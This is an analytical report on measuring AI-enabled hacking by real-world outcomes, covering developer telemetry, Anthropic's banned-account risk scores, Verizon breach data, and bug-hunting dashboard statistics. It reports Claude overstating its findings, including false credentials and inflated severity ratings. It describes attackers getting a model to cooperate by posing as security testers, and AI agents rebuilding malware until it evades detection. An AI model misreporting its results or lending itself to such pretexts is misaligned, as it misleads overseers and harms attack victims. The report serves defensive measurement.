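# Measuring AI hacking ability by real-world outcomes

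## What an AI developer sees of an attack, and what it misses

Large language models can write code, operate other programs and search software for flaws. Security teams use them to fix weaknesses, and criminals and spies use them to break into computers. The strongest models mostly run on servers their developers control, so a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI can record what a customer typed, what the model answered, which tools it called and how automatic classifiers scored the exchange. These records, called telemetry, often cover an attempted attack in great detail but contain little about the result. For example, a developer may have three days of prompts from someone preparing to break into a hospital's network and never learn whether the person got in.

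Measuring AI hacking ability by real-world outcomes is meant to fill this gap with outcome signals, which are evidence from outside the developer's logs that an attempt succeeded or failed. These signals can include a new entry in a public list of software flaws, a payment to a bug hunter, a software maintainer's rejection of a worthless report, or a tool that investigators find on a victim's machine.

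### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) is stricter. Under it, a weakness counts only if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to read data, alter data or put a system out of service). The program gives disclosed vulnerabilities public identifiers, known as CVEs, through authorised bodies called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which make the software concerned.

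An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that successfully uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept usually achieves less. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for code that shows a bug can be reproduced or reached, for instance by crashing the program, and that may be of no use to an attacker. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses it for code that would allow exploitation when run. A count of proofs of concept therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

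A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix exists, while an n-day is one they exploit after its disclosure or repair, on machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. The fix helps attackers, because they can compare the program before and after the update to see what changed. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied the "patch gap" in the Firefox browser. They found that a median of 19 days passed between a fix appearing in the public source code and its release to users, even though Firefox's maker, Mozilla, is quick by industry standards.

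A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is one that a catalogue lists because there is evidence that it has been used in real attacks. CISA and the security firm VulnCheck keep different catalogues. In triage, a maintainer, company or platform decides whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. A scaffold is the software around a model (tools, memory, checks, coordination of several agents) that lets it carry out long tasks.

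### One attack, from first prompt to stolen file

Suppose a man wants the design files of an engineering firm. He opens an account with an AI developer and tells the model that he works for a security company, which the firm has hired to test its defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group's human operators got Anthropic's model Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. In the man's case, only the developer has any record at this point, and the prompt and account details it holds don't establish whether his story is true.

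The man has connected the model to a scaffold, a program on his own computer. When the next step is a network scan, the model outputs the command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output to the model with the next request. The developer therefore has the command and as much of the output as the scaffold sent back. The engineering firm's firewall may also log the scan, among the many others that reach any machine on the open internet.

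The scan finds a file-transfer server without last week's security update. The model compares the server program before and after the update, finds the flaw it fixed and writes an exploit. The program's maintainer has a record of the flaw but not of the man using it. With a zero-day, the maintainer would have no record of the flaw either. The man then closes the session and tests the exploit on a copy of the server at home, where nobody else has a record of the trials.

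The next morning he runs the exploit against the firm from a rented machine abroad. The firm's server log may contain one odd request, but the AI developer's log contains no sign of the attack until he gives the model a list of internal machine names and asks which is likely to hold the design files. His message looks like good evidence of a break-in, though someone practising on a training network would write much the same thing.

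The thief finds the file and copies it to the rented machine. If the firm logs outbound transfers, it may have a record of a large one. If it notices the theft, it calls in an incident responder, a specialist who reconstructs break-ins. She may work out when the thief got in, which flaw he exploited and which tools he used, but she may be unable to tell that a model wrote the exploit. If the firm never notices the theft, only the thief has a complete record of the attack.

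### Why the logs stop short

The imagined thief ran commands on his own machines, so the developer could no longer follow the attack. Anthropic could see more in the espionage case because the attackers had built a scaffold that fed results back to Claude. The company could follow scans, stolen passwords and database queries across several days. But the attackers downloaded the results to their own system and appear to have handed their access to other teams, whose later work may not have involved Claude. Anthropic validated "a handful of successful intrusions" among roughly 30 targets.

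Attackers can also split work between models, so each provider may hold only its own part of the conversation. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker, probably an individual or a small group, who used at least two commercial AI providers. One was the main tool-builder and planner, and the other helped when the attacker was stuck inside a particular network. Some of the work may reach no provider. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found an attack framework that connected to several leading commercial models and to local ones, which run on hardware the user chooses. The same article describes thieves who break into companies' cloud accounts and resell the use of AI models. In those cases, a developer's account data would point to the victim of the theft.

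A log can also contain false claims of success. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the espionage campaign. It reported login credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Researchers who test models avoid this problem by testing the result directly. In the Firefox tests of Xiao and colleagues, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the browser engine's protections normally block, and it had to succeed on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one. A developer reading the log of a live attack cannot verify success this way because it cannot plant a secret in the victim's network.

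### The sequence of outcomes

"The AI hacked it" can refer to events of very different weight. It helps to arrange them by how much has to have happened.

| Outcome | What has happened | Who can usually confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate finding | A person or model has proposed a flaw that nobody has checked | Nobody yet |
| Confirmed flaw | Triage has found the flaw to be real | The maintainer or an outside reviewer |
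| Published CVE | An authorised body has issued an identifier and published the record | Anyone |
| Working exploit | Code uses the flaw to gain something the software should refuse | Whoever can run it on a vulnerable copy |
| Attack on a real target | Someone has used the exploit on a system without its owner's permission | The attacker, sometimes the target |
| Damage | The attack has cost the target data, money or service | The target, sometimes much later |

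Even when a model starts from a known flaw, it produces a working exploit less often than a crash. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, 18 Firefox security patches. It produced a crash that proved the bug for 14 of them and a working exploit for 8. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code, it produced crashes for 18 and exploits for 8. These flaws were all known to be real because the vendors had already fixed them, but a model searching for new flaws also produces candidates that may not be real. On the public dashboard of its bug-hunting programme, Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage.

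An automated check can confirm that an exploit worked without showing which flaw it used. Cheng and colleagues report results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 repaired vulnerabilities in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve a secret string. Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 tasks, but it used the flaw named in the task in only 157 of them. The smaller number is the more suitable count of exploits for particular vulnerabilities.

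Real attacks do not always follow the order of the table. A zero-day attack comes before the CVE, and many break-ins need no software flaw. In the case that AWS investigated, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, through weak passwords and management pages open to the internet. AWS observed no exploitation of a FortiGate vulnerability, so a count of new CVEs would have missed the whole first stage of that campaign.

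### Capability, attempts and success

What a model can do, how often people try to misuse it and how often they succeed are separate quantities, and evidence about one regularly passes for evidence about another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a simple multiplication that keeps attempts and successes apart:

10 actors × 200 attacks per actor per year × 0.064 probability of success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million per year

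On these illustrative values, 2,000 attempts produce 128 successes. A developer whose logs captured all 2,000 attempts still could not tell whether 6.4% or 0.64% of them succeeded, and so whether the yearly loss was about $100 million or about $10 million. None of the factors multiplied together to estimate the loss measures capability alone. A better model might raise the chance of success, draw in new attackers, or let each attacker try more often, and the chance of success also depends on the defenders.

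Capability, the number of attempts and actual harm do not always rise together. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could not compile custom exploits or repair failed ones, mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attack paths, and moved on when a target was well defended. The attacker still compromised hundreds of devices by making a very large number of attempts. Mythos Preview's test results are strong evidence of capability, but Anthropic had kept the model from general release, and the results don't measure how often criminals attempt attacks. Even a developer's assessment of real misuse may not separate actual harm from potential harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored accounts that Anthropic had banned, but its measure of impact included consequences "actual or potential", so a high score does not establish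 that anyone suffered harm.

### Why a test score can fall behind

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release, usually with their own scaffold or a standard one. Users then improve on that setup. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways to do so without outside help: run the model more times, allow it more steps per run, have it rewrite its instructions after a failure, train it further on its own successes, or have it redesign the scaffold's workflow. The published developer tests surveyed in the paper mainly covered the first. OpenAI's test of o3 and o4-mini allowed 12 runs and Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30, but neither varied the other four.

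The effect of extra tries is easy to calculate. If a model solves a task in *c* of *n* recorded runs, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. A task that a model solves in 3 runs out of 12 has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@5 of 84%. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software gets those five tries. One who faces a login page that locks after repeated failures may get a single try, which is why Wei and colleagues treat the two settings separately.

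They used 8 hours of computing on the H100, a high-end chip, to raise an agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting level. The model was a small open one and the puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, so the size of the gain may not carry over to leading models and hard targets. ExploitBench, a set of 41 repaired flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, provides some evidence from harder tasks. Cheng and colleagues report that when every model got the same scaffold, only Mythos Preview achieved full code execution, on 21 flaws. One other model achieved it on 2 flaws with a proprietary scaffold. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which also used benchmarks, found that agents with a fixed scaffold levelled off under repeated attempts, while a system that diagnosed each failure and revised the scaffold kept improving.

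Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the attacker can normally tell whether an attempt gained access. The developer would most like to have this information but lacks it.

A test score may also overstate what customers can do with a model on the day of release, even if it understates what they can do a year later. Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers of the public models, and ran the Firefox exploits only against the browser's JavaScript engine. They note that a real campaign also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

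### Faults in the outside evidence

People collected the available outcome signals for other purposes, and none is ground truth without qualification. An entry in the KEV catalogue does not prove that an attack succeeded, because CISA's definition of "active exploitation" includes failed attempts, even one against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning and published proofs of concept do not count. The catalogue also misses some real attacks, because it lists a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE and a clear remedy.

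CVE counts depend on judgement and disclosure. Under the CVE Program's rules, a numbering authority that cannot decide whether two problems are separately fixable should issue one identifier, and several products that share the same faulty code also share one. Flaws that people find and keep secret for attacks are not counted. Counts of public exploit code, by contrast, can overstate the number of working exploits. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were fixed in October 2026, hundreds of proofs of concept that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one, according to Help Net Security.

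Careful counts also change. Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026 showed fewer findings reported to maintainers than the October edition, because the company had discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings and had withdrawn some of the rest.

Records of actual attacks are also incomplete, because an attack is recorded only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was used and publishes a report. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026 and graded the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 of them. Only 119 entries name a model. The other 170 give a developer no way to tell whether its own logs are worth searching, and linking an attack to one customer's session is difficult in any case. Developers' own publications are selective in another way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes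 its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, and warns that they are not typical misuse.

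## Developers' records of banned accounts

When Anthropic or OpenAI catches a customer using its models to hack, it closes the account and can review the prompts, answers and tool calls that led to the ban. Guru and colleagues did this for 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Their study describes in detail what people ask Claude for when they plan or carry out an attack. Because it draws mostly on Anthropic's own records, it is also a good test of how much a developer can learn about the results of attacks from telemetry alone.

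### From a banned account to a data point

The study sorts activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, avoiding detection or moving from one machine to the next. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and each technique has a number. For instance, T1587 is "Develop Capabilities", and its sub-technique T1587.001 is writing malware.

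Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to entries in the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Accounts averaged about 17 observations, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so an observation is probably one technique in one account rather than one event. If so, someone who had Claude draft a single phishing email and someone who used it to send 50,000 would each add one observation.

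An observation also doesn't show that anyone carried out the technique. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's latest Data Breach Investigations Report, includes an earlier version of the same analysis. That version groups people who had the model write code for a technique with people who had the model perform it. A script for copying files out of a company's network therefore counts as exfiltration (the theft of data) even if nobody ran it.

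Much of the recorded activity was preparation. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware, about 65% used it to disguise files or code, and about 55% used it to disable or get around security tools. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving through a network after breaking into part of it. Lateral movement, exfiltration, gaining higher privileges and "impact" (roughly, disruption or destruction) together made up 8.7% of all observations.

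So Anthropic's records are fullest for the stage when an attack has no result to record. The counts could mean that attackers rarely use AI once they are inside a network, or that they use it there through other models and tools that Anthropic can't observe.

### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave every account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts.

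| Part | Points | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, threat-intelligence signals, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the harm requested, and the interface used |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of the consequences |

"Vulnerability" here measures how much the model could contribute, not software flaws. Programmatic access and coding agents such as Claude Code score highest because they can automate actions. Claude itself grades technical sophistication from the account's prompts and tool use.

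Impact is the part of the score closest to an outcome, but it is still mostly a judgement because it can include potential consequences. The score has no separate entry for a confirmed victim, so someone who used Claude to steal from a hospital could score about the same as someone who used it to write a program that could do so.

ARiES adds the points for threat, vulnerability and impact, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply the three, so that a zero for any of them makes the result zero. A hypothetical account with 28 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would get 0 if the parts were multiplied, but its ARiES score would be 58, well above the study's average of 46.8. An account could reach 70 with no points for impact.

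Guru and colleagues chose addition so that their detection systems could catch malicious users early, before there is a victim. They give the example of someone with clear malicious intent who builds working malware with Claude, where Anthropic has no evidence that anyone has deployed it. They acknowledge that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". The design is sensible for deciding which account to investigate next, and is a problem only when somebody reads a rise in the scores as a rise in successful attacks.

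Guru and colleagues tested the score only by comparing it with a version that left out technical sophistication. The ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed. The rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the top six accounts stayed in the same places. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on Claude's rating of a hacker's skill. The study didn't test whether accounts with higher scores had more victims, which would require a list of victims.

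The same caution applies to the study's strongest predictor, the use of Claude for lateral movement. Accounts that used it this way averaged 56.4 points, nearly 10 above the overall mean. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, since the study describes lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight per actor, though it is also plausible that these people are more dangerous.

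### The comparison with Verizon's breaches

Verizon collects anonymised records of security incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party has obtained data, so potential exposure doesn't count. Verizon's breach records are therefore much closer to a measure of outcomes than anything in Anthropic's logs, and a joint analysis by the two companies seems like a way to link attempts to results.

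Its figures differ from those in Anthropic's own publication.

| | Joint analysis | Anthropic's June study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2025 to February 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Accounts | 793 | 832 |
| Observations | 9,897 in the comparison with known malware | 13,873 |
| Median techniques per account | About 15 | 16 |
| Risk levels reported | Under 1% high or critical | Medium or higher: 33.5% in the first half-year, 56.1% in the second |

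Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data and extended the period to 12 for its own study, which accounts for the 39 extra accounts but not for the gap in observations. Those 39 accounts would have needed about 100 techniques each to fill the gap, and Verizon reports that even the extreme cases involved only 40 or 50. The two analyses must also have counted or filtered techniques differently. The smaller figure may include only the techniques Verizon could compare with MITRE's list of malicious software.

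The two risk figures can both be correct. If both publications use the same risk levels, nearly all the accounts at "medium or higher" were medium, and fewer than eight of Verizon's 793 accounts were above medium. In that case, the increase to 56% was almost entirely a shift from low to medium risk.

Verizon used the list of malicious software to check whether AI was leading attackers to unusual methods. For each observation, it counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used the technique. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly speeds up methods defenders already know how to detect. The evidence that attackers used familiar techniques is good, but as Verizon notes, the method couldn't have found a new one because every observation had to fit an existing entry in ATT&CK.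 The catalogue also has no entry for an AI agent that plans and links the stages of an attack, which Guru and colleagues regard as what distinguishes the most dangerous users.

The joint analysis compared percentages from two datasets and did not link any banned account to a confirmed breach. Of the 837 observations that concerned getting into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% the exploitation of vulnerabilities. In Verizon's own data, phishing was the way in for 16% of breaches and exploitation for 31%. The near match between the exploitation figures means very little, because the first is a share of the techniques that banned Claude users worked on and the second is a share of breaches by attackers of every kind, with or without AI.

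Verizon tentatively concludes that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, because phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years even though banned users often sought help with it. That could be right, but the share would also stay level if phishing breaches and other breaches were rising at the same rate. Verizon adds that it can't measure fraud against individuals, where better-written messages may have helped criminals more.

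The two datasets also cover different periods. According to the web page of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the incidents took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. That period overlaps with Anthropic's data for eight months, but it doesn't include the last months of Anthropic's data, when the risk scores were higher. Matching individual accounts to individual victims would require identifying details that both companies removed before publication.

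### GTG-1002

Anthropic's records of the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 extend unusually far into the attack. Anthropic labels the group behind the campaign GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues give the campaign the maximum ARiES score of 100, although it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

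GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffold. The operators ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and set up those tools so Claude could call them directly. Claude scanned dozens of internet-facing services and exploited a flaw in a public web server that let it pass commands into the victim's internal cloud network. There it collected private keys and access tokens, used them to reach other systems, and gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. A human directed the final download.

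Even records this full don't give a precise success rate. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of intrusions among roughly 30 targets, which is a success rate of about 10% if "handful" means three and about 17% if it means five. The June study reports only that the group compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

Claude overstated its findings during the campaign, so counting the successes it reported would have given too high a total. Any developer that tries to measure outcomes by searching its logs for claims of success faces the same problem, because the model generates most of those claims in an automated attack.

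GTG-1002 would have scored 100, the maximum, whether it had compromised three confirmed victims or all 30 of its targets, so the score doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

### Did the risk really rise?

The most quoted result of the June study is that the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. In the longer version of the study, Guru and colleagues write that this suggests AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations more easily. Anthropic's short summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is more cautious and calls the figures "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more threatening.

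The gap of 22.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 416 accounts in each half-year, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points. How to interpret the gap depends on how accounts entered the sample and how they were scored.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 low-risk and 500 medium-risk people misuse Claude in each half of the year, and that nothing about them changes. In the first half, Anthropic catches and documents 30% of both groups, which gives 300 low-risk and 150 medium-risk accounts, so 33% are medium-risk. In the second half, its investigators concentrate on the more serious cases. They document 20% of the low-risk group and 50% of the medium-risk group, which gives 200 and 250 accounts, so 56% are medium-risk.

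Selection could explain the whole rise only if medium-risk accounts had become about two and a half times more likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. That is a large change for half a year, but it could have happened at a company that was building new detection systems and had just uncovered GTG-1002.

Detection can also affect the scores directly. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals that Anthropic used to rate risk, and classifier scores are an input to the impact part of ARiES. A more sensitive classifier could therefore flag more accounts and raise each account's score.

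The sample is also biased because Anthropic kept only the accounts with enough detail to map. Running an attack through Claude Code leaves a much longer record than asking a few questions about malware. About 80% of the accounts in the study involved misuse of Claude Code. If more attackers moved to such tools during the year, more of the hands-on cases would have had enough detail to be included.

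The study offers some evidence that the move to coding agents did not by itself raise the scores, even though the formula awards extra points for them. People who used only the chat interface, only the programmatic one or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. The effect of a more capable Claude is harder to rule out. The other half of the vulnerability part measures how far the model can enable the harm that the user requests, so a user's score could rise even if their behavior stayed the same.

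The size of the reported change also depends on where the boundary between low and medium lies. Across the whole year, roughly 45% of accounts were at medium or above, so the boundary is near the middle of the distribution, where many accounts have similar scores. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an upward shift of about 0.6 standard deviations is enough to produce the reported change. That shift is real, but smaller than a reader might infer from "1.7 times as many".

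The best support for the trend comes from the techniques, which don't depend on the scoring formula. Between the two half-years, the search for user accounts on a target system rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%. Development of malware and other capabilities fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%. All four changes fit a move from preparing attacks towards running them, but they are small. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the study describes the concentration in the early stages of attacks as stable throughout the year. Better detection of live operations could also have produced some of the change.

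Finally, all of these people used Claude. A criminal who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in the autumn of 2025 would appear in Anthropic's data as a new threat without adding to the worldwide total. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, says the company was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several models. The February edition (2026) adds that they may use different models at different points in an operation. An account that looks low-risk to Anthropic may therefore belong to someone who did the dangerous part elsewhere.

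The technique counts suggest there was probably some real shift towards hands-on work among the accounts Anthropic documented. The 1.7-fold figure is a poor estimate of the size of that shift, and it can't be converted into a number of additional breaches. Later comparisons may be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic says it is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques that go with high ARiES scores. Future samples should therefore contain more high-scoring accounts even if attackers stay the same.

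### The reports of autumn 2026

Developers also publish periodic threat reports, which describe selected cases at length and include more about outcomes than the statistical study does. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A lead from a partner or a public source may come with evidence of what happened to a victim, which the developer's own records would lack.

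Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case concerns GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor whose activity is consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. The actor used AI to build phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort stolen data. When security software detected the actor's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until it escaped detection.

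Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations as targets, but this figure combines planning, reconnaissance and live operations, so it isn't a count of break-ins. Anthropic reports that the actor took mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The actor also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels and used their systems to direct guests towards malware. Microsoft had published a report on that method in July 2026, which gives this part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

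The report is also fairly careful to separate what Anthropic found from what criminals claimed. In a group of cases it connects to the ShinyHunters extortion gang, it states as fact that the operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to force a payment. It also states as fact that another member of the group used one software company's systems to extract data on roughly 200 of its customers. But it says that the operators "claimed" they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and that one attacker "claimed" to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies he had also extorted. Any estimate of the total damage should count these claims separately from the findings.

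Anthropic says that it attempts to measure "uplift", which it defines partly as how much more harm AI caused than would have occurred without it. Logs don't record what would have happened without AI. They can show that agents did nearly all the work in one theft, which involved more than 2,100 sets of access tokens and took about 34 hours, but not how long the same people would have needed without Claude or whether they would have tried. Because the report consists of cases chosen for being notable, it also can't be used to extend the June trend by another half-year.

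OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 covers influence operations rather than hacking, but its method of checking results is relevant. Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors, so OpenAI's logs contained detailed claims of success, which the company compared with outside evidence. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist leader. A Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event, and a member of the European Parliament had responded to Polish coverage of it.

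OpenAI rated the campaign at the second-highest level of a six-point impact scale, citing evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly. This rating depends on events that other people can check, whereas ARiES does not require such events. However, news articles about an influence operation are easier to find than break-ins, because the operation is meant to be noticed.

Other claims in the operators' reports failed the check. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions misleading calculations that appeared to inflate the campaigns' effectiveness. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI could not corroborate everything, and the operators had asked its models to find incidents that the operators had no part in but could take credit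 for. If OpenAI had relied only on its logs, it would have credited the operators with other people's work.

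## Bug hunts run by AI developers and their partners

OpenAI could check the Russian operators' claims only where outsiders had reacted to their work. A developer can check results far more regularly when it runs the model itself on software whose maintainers will answer its reports. It knows which model it used and what that model found, and it can follow each finding until someone confirms, rejects or fixes it.

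On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source projects found 5,500 more between April and October. The partners' total comes from a survey of some of them, so outsiders can't trace it to individual flaws. A few partners gave more detail, including Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. This is good evidence because Firefox's maintainers judged the flaws and repaired them.

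For its own scanning of open-source software, Anthropic publishes a count at every stage.

### Anthropic's dashboard, stage by stage

The November figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, as updated on 2 November, and the May figures come from its first edition. The percentages are calculated from the November counts.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|
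| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by the firm | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
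| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12.4% of reports |
| Identifiers issued | 88 | 733, of which 230 are CVEs | CVEs: 4.5% of reports |

The identifiers that aren't CVEs are GitHub Security Advisories, notices that a project publishes on the code-hosting site GitHub. One finding can have both.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 134 had reached a maintainer by November, 17 had a patch and 6 had a CVE. Many of the findings were only weeks old, so these rates aren't final. The share of reports with a patch rose from 6% to 12% between May and November. Over the same period, the share that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71% as the number of reports more than tripled.

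Findings reach maintainers by two routes. In the first, one of six security firms engaged by Anthropic reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates it and writes the report. In the second, Anthropic sends the finding without this check, sometimes because the maintainer has asked for everything. By November, 63% of all reports had been sent without this check, so the well-known figure of 94.2% doesn't describe most of what maintainers received.

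"Confirmed" is also a broad category that includes bugs already reported by others and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes and recommends counting patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure. A patch is better evidence because the program's maintainer wrote it after deciding that the problem was worth the work.

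### Three ratings of the same flaw

A flaw's severity rating depends on who assigns it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes three ratings, all on the same four-level scale. Claude assigns one when it first analyses the finding, an outside firm assigns another during its review, and the maintainer may assign a third, usually in a published advisory.

The dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings.

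| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave exactly the same severity rating to 88% of the findings. Where they differed, the firms lowered the rating 169 times and raised it 56 times. The firms upheld only 56% of Claude's "critical" ratings, but they lowered most of the others by one level, to "high". The share of findings rated "high" or above therefore fell only slightly, from 76.6% in Claude's ratings to 75.5% in the firms'.

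Maintainers disagreed with Claude's severity ratings much more. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, looked at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude had rated 91.5% of them "high" or "critical", while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

Anthropic's explanation is that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude can't consult when it rates a flaw. It says the firms do take that context into account, but their ratings are so close to Claude's that they may be missing much of it. The two comparisons cover different findings, though, and Garrity's includes only those a maintainer had already rated. A firm that sees Claude's rating before giving its own might also lean towards it.

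The maintainer's rating is usually the best of the three for judging how useful a flaw is to an attacker, because the maintainer knows how people use the program and which parts of it are exposed. However, fewer findings have a maintainer's rating than have either of the other two.

### From 23,019 findings to 126 CVEs

In July 2026 VulnCheck compared the total of 23,019 findings that Anthropic had announced in May with what had become public since. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), 1,611 were on Anthropic's public ledger, a list of findings it has reported or plans to report, and 126 had become published CVEs, about one for every 183 findings.

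This looks damning, and it could have several explanations. Most of the findings could be false, or they could be waiting for review or for a disclosure deadline to pass. Maintainers could also be fixing flaws without requesting a CVE.

Of the 22,893 findings without a CVE, 21,408 (about 94%) weren't on the ledger, so most of the loss happened between the model's output and the first report to a maintainer.

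By May, the outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 candidates, or 8%, and Anthropic had reported 467 of the 1,726 they confirmed. The review queue has since grown, because between 22 May and 2 November the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day while Claude produced about 91. By November, the firms had yet to review nearly 32,000 candidates. Excluding the 3,225 that Anthropic sent out unchecked, they would need almost three years to review the rest at that rate, even if Claude found nothing more.

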